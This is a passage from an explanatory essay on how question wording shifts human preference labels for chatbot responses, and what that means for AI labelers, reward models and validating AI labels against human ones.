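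Ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses may differ partly because seeing a second response gives the labeler new information. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings changed when people saw two responses together. A response can look thorough until the labeler sees a better one, and lowering its rating is then sensible.

McKenzie and colleagues also describe an illusion in which two identical table tops appear to have different shapes. A man who regained his sight after forty years of blindness sees them as the same size because his impaired vision makes it hard for him to interpret flat images as objects in space. An AI labeler that ignores the wording could similarly be missing information that people use.

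This defense depends on how someone chose the wording. If a developer picks it from a template or at random, an inference from it is reasonable but wrong. For example, Kapetanovic and colleagues put random earlier scores in their prompts, and a judge had no way to know they were random. McKenzie and colleagues accept that cues can mislead, and they do not claim that people construct all preferences rationally. A social security number also seems unlikely to reveal anything about the value of a keyboard.

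Even accurate cues can cause problems in training. If labelers prefer a response because of something they inferred from the instruction, a reward model that isn't given the instruction will learn the preference as if it were based on the response alone.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving people the information directly. Someone who knows that the standard treatment saves 85 percent of patients will not be much influenced by whether a new one is described as saving 80 percent or losing 20 percent. A labeling interface could likewise show a few typical responses before asking for a rating.

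### What choices alone cannot show

Each of these positions requires a judgment about which shifts are errors, and people's choices alone are not enough to make it. Armstrong and Mindermann explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that many combinations of what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions would produce the same behavior.

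In the example with two wordings, suppose people's leanings toward A follow a bell curve and a wording shifts everyone's leaning by the same amount. The share who really prefer A then depends on which wording distorts their answers.

| Assumption | Share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| Only the wording that favors B distorts answers | 80% |
| Both wordings distort answers equally, in opposite directions | 69% |
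| Only the wording that favors A distorts answers | 55% |

All three assumptions fit the data perfectly. More answers to the same two questions would make the 80 and the 55 more precise, but wouldn't make any of the assumptions more likely.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. One very simple explanation is that people are perfectly rational and want exactly what they choose, including A under one wording and B under another. Another is that they want the opposite of whatever they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such explanations are about as simple as any other, so ruling them out requires an assumption that cannot be drawn from behavior alone.

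Bernheim and Rangel reach a similar conclusion about a person who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward best when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

Developers have other evidence, such as labelers' stated reasons and tests of whether they understood the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference besides robustness to wording: it stays stable over time, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person does. None of this evidence is conclusive, but together it can make some explanations much less plausible than others.

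A bias can even be useful if the developer has the right model of it. In *Human Irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulated people to study how well an observer could infer what someone wants. When the observer modeled the irrationality correctly, an irrational person's behavior could reveal more than a rational person's.

A developer can use a known framing effect to learn about the strength of a preference. Suppose one wording adds 0.5 to the score difference in favor of A, another subtracts 0.5, and there is no random error. If a person susceptible to the wording chooses A both times, she must prefer it by more than 0.5, and if she switches, she must be within 0.5 of indifference. Choosing A both times would show only that she prefers A if she were immune to the wording.

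Chan and colleagues also found that treating a systematic bias as random error could be worse than making no inference at all. The standard Bradley-Terry formula treats a framing effect in the labels as random error. An AI labeler that reproduces a known human effect could therefore be more informative than one that removes it, but only if the reward model is designed to account for the effect.

### Validating AI labels against human labels

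Developers usually judge an AI labeler by its agreement with human labels, which they normally collect under one wording. Suppose the percentages in the example describe 100 pairs of responses instead of 100 people. Under both wordings, people choose A on 55 pairs and B on 20. On the other 25, their choice depends on the wording. The table shows how three AI labelers would score if they saw the same wording as the people.

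| AI labeler | Agreement when the wording favors A | Agreement when the wording favors B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts as people do | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers as people do when the wording favors A | 100% | 75% |
| Always answers as people do when the wording favors B | 75% | 100% |

To a developer with human labels from only the wording that favors A, two labelers would look perfect and the third 25 points worse. All three give the same labels on the 75 pairs where people are consistent. The entire gap comes from pairs on which people have no preference that holds under both wordings, and using the other wording would reverse the ranking of the two fixed labelers.

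If a developer wants to measure how well AI labels capture people's preferences, using human labels as the standard is circular, because it assumes that human labels capture those preferences. A framing effect in the human labels is a reason to doubt that assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers who replace human evaluators with LLM judges still assume that human ratings measure something stable.

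Collecting more human labels under the same wording would not help. Adjusting the AI labeler's prompt to raise agreement could make matters worse, because the developer could be tuning it toward the shared bias. A reward model trained on the AI labels would then look accurate on a test set with the same bias. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it is already one step removed from the quality of the final model.

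Checking AI labels against human labels is not circular if the aim is to predict what people would say under that wording, because the human labels are the target. It becomes circular when a developer treats the same agreement figure as evidence of preferences that hold across framings, or of what people would endorse.

A better validation set would include several wordings, randomly assigned to participants, and enough participants to estimate the majority answer to each pair under each wording. If the majority answer is the same under every wording, an AI labeler that disagrees with it is probably wrong. If the majority answer changes, the developer could report how often the labeler agrees with the majority under each wording instead of including these pairs in a single agreement score.

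This would only partly solve the problem, since it could reveal only the effects of features the developer varied. A bias that appears under every tested wording, like the impatience in Goldin and Reck's example, would remain in the standard. Detecting such a bias requires other evidence, such as whether users could complete their task with the answer or still valued it a week later.

### What to do when people's answers shift

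Any policy for such labels involves a tradeoff. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms, including consumer sovereignty and the independence of a person's welfare from context. These two are in tension in the example, because a label that must be the same for a pair under every wording cannot also match what people say under each one.

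The table shows what four policies would do with the example. The score gaps come from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Policy | Share of labels for A | Score gap | Framing effect left in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shift | 80% or 55%, depending on the wording | 1.39 or 0.20 | All of it |
| Average the two wordings | 67.5% | 0.73 | None |
| Abstain when a person's answers conflict | 73%, from three quarters of people | 1.01 | None |
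| Use one procedure that people endorse | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure | Whatever that procedure causes |

Keeping the shift between wordings makes sense for simulating people. For training, it works only if the reward model is also given the wording. A reward model given only the responses would receive equal numbers of labels from both wordings and learn the average anyway.

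Averaging works better for the order of two responses than for wording, because the average across wordings depends on which ones the developer includes. If one wording produced 80 percent and another 55 percent, the average would be 67.5. Adding a third wording that also produced 55 percent would lower it to about 63, even though the responses were the same. Bernheim and Rangel raise this objection to any rule that counts versions of a choice. They add that people may think most clearly under a rare version.

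The average also understates the size of the majority among consistent choosers, because it splits the people who follow the wording equally between A and B. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum with two possible wordings. If a proposal needed 70 percent to pass and its support matched the figures for A, it would fail on the average of 67.5 percent, even though 73 percent of consistent voters support it.

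Abstaining is closest to Bernheim and Rangel's approach. It avoids inventing preferences for people who may have none, but it requires asking each person more than once, and it discards many close pairs. An AI labeler can easily answer under both wordings, with no memory of its first answer. But the model may change its answer on different pairs than people do. A developer who drops only the pairs where the model changes its answer could discard clear human preferences and keep labels on pairs where people's answers depend on the wording.

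The remaining policy is to accept that the procedure helps create the preference and try to choose a good procedure. Slovic quotes a proposal that designers of environmental surveys should act less like archaeologists uncovering existing values and more like architects building a defensible expression of them. Designers of labeling tasks are in a similar position. Lambert writes that "Every interface shapes the preference it captures", so they cannot avoid choosing a procedure.

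A defensible procedure might describe the options in more than one way, separate questions of fact from questions of taste, provide the information that people would otherwise guess from the wording, and allow ties. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend improving elicitation for constructed preferences and excluding or giving less weight to answers from people who have no view. The result could fall outside the range of 55 to 80 percent, because better information could change the minds of people who had been consistent.

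It is difficult to decide who should approve the procedure. People could vote on it, but the wording of that question might influence their answers too. Developers could check this by asking about the procedure in several ways. If support were much more stable than the labels themselves, there would be some reason to trust the approval, but if it also shifted with the wording, the approval would have the same problem as the labels.

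Designers also considerably influence the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that information on the screen can steer labelers toward the standard an algorithm assumes. Slovic discusses a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about doctors. A doctor who explains treatment options helps form the patient's preference, and MacLean argues that the doctor should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. Publishing the labeling instructions and screen layout would at least let outsiders see how a developer had shaped the answers.
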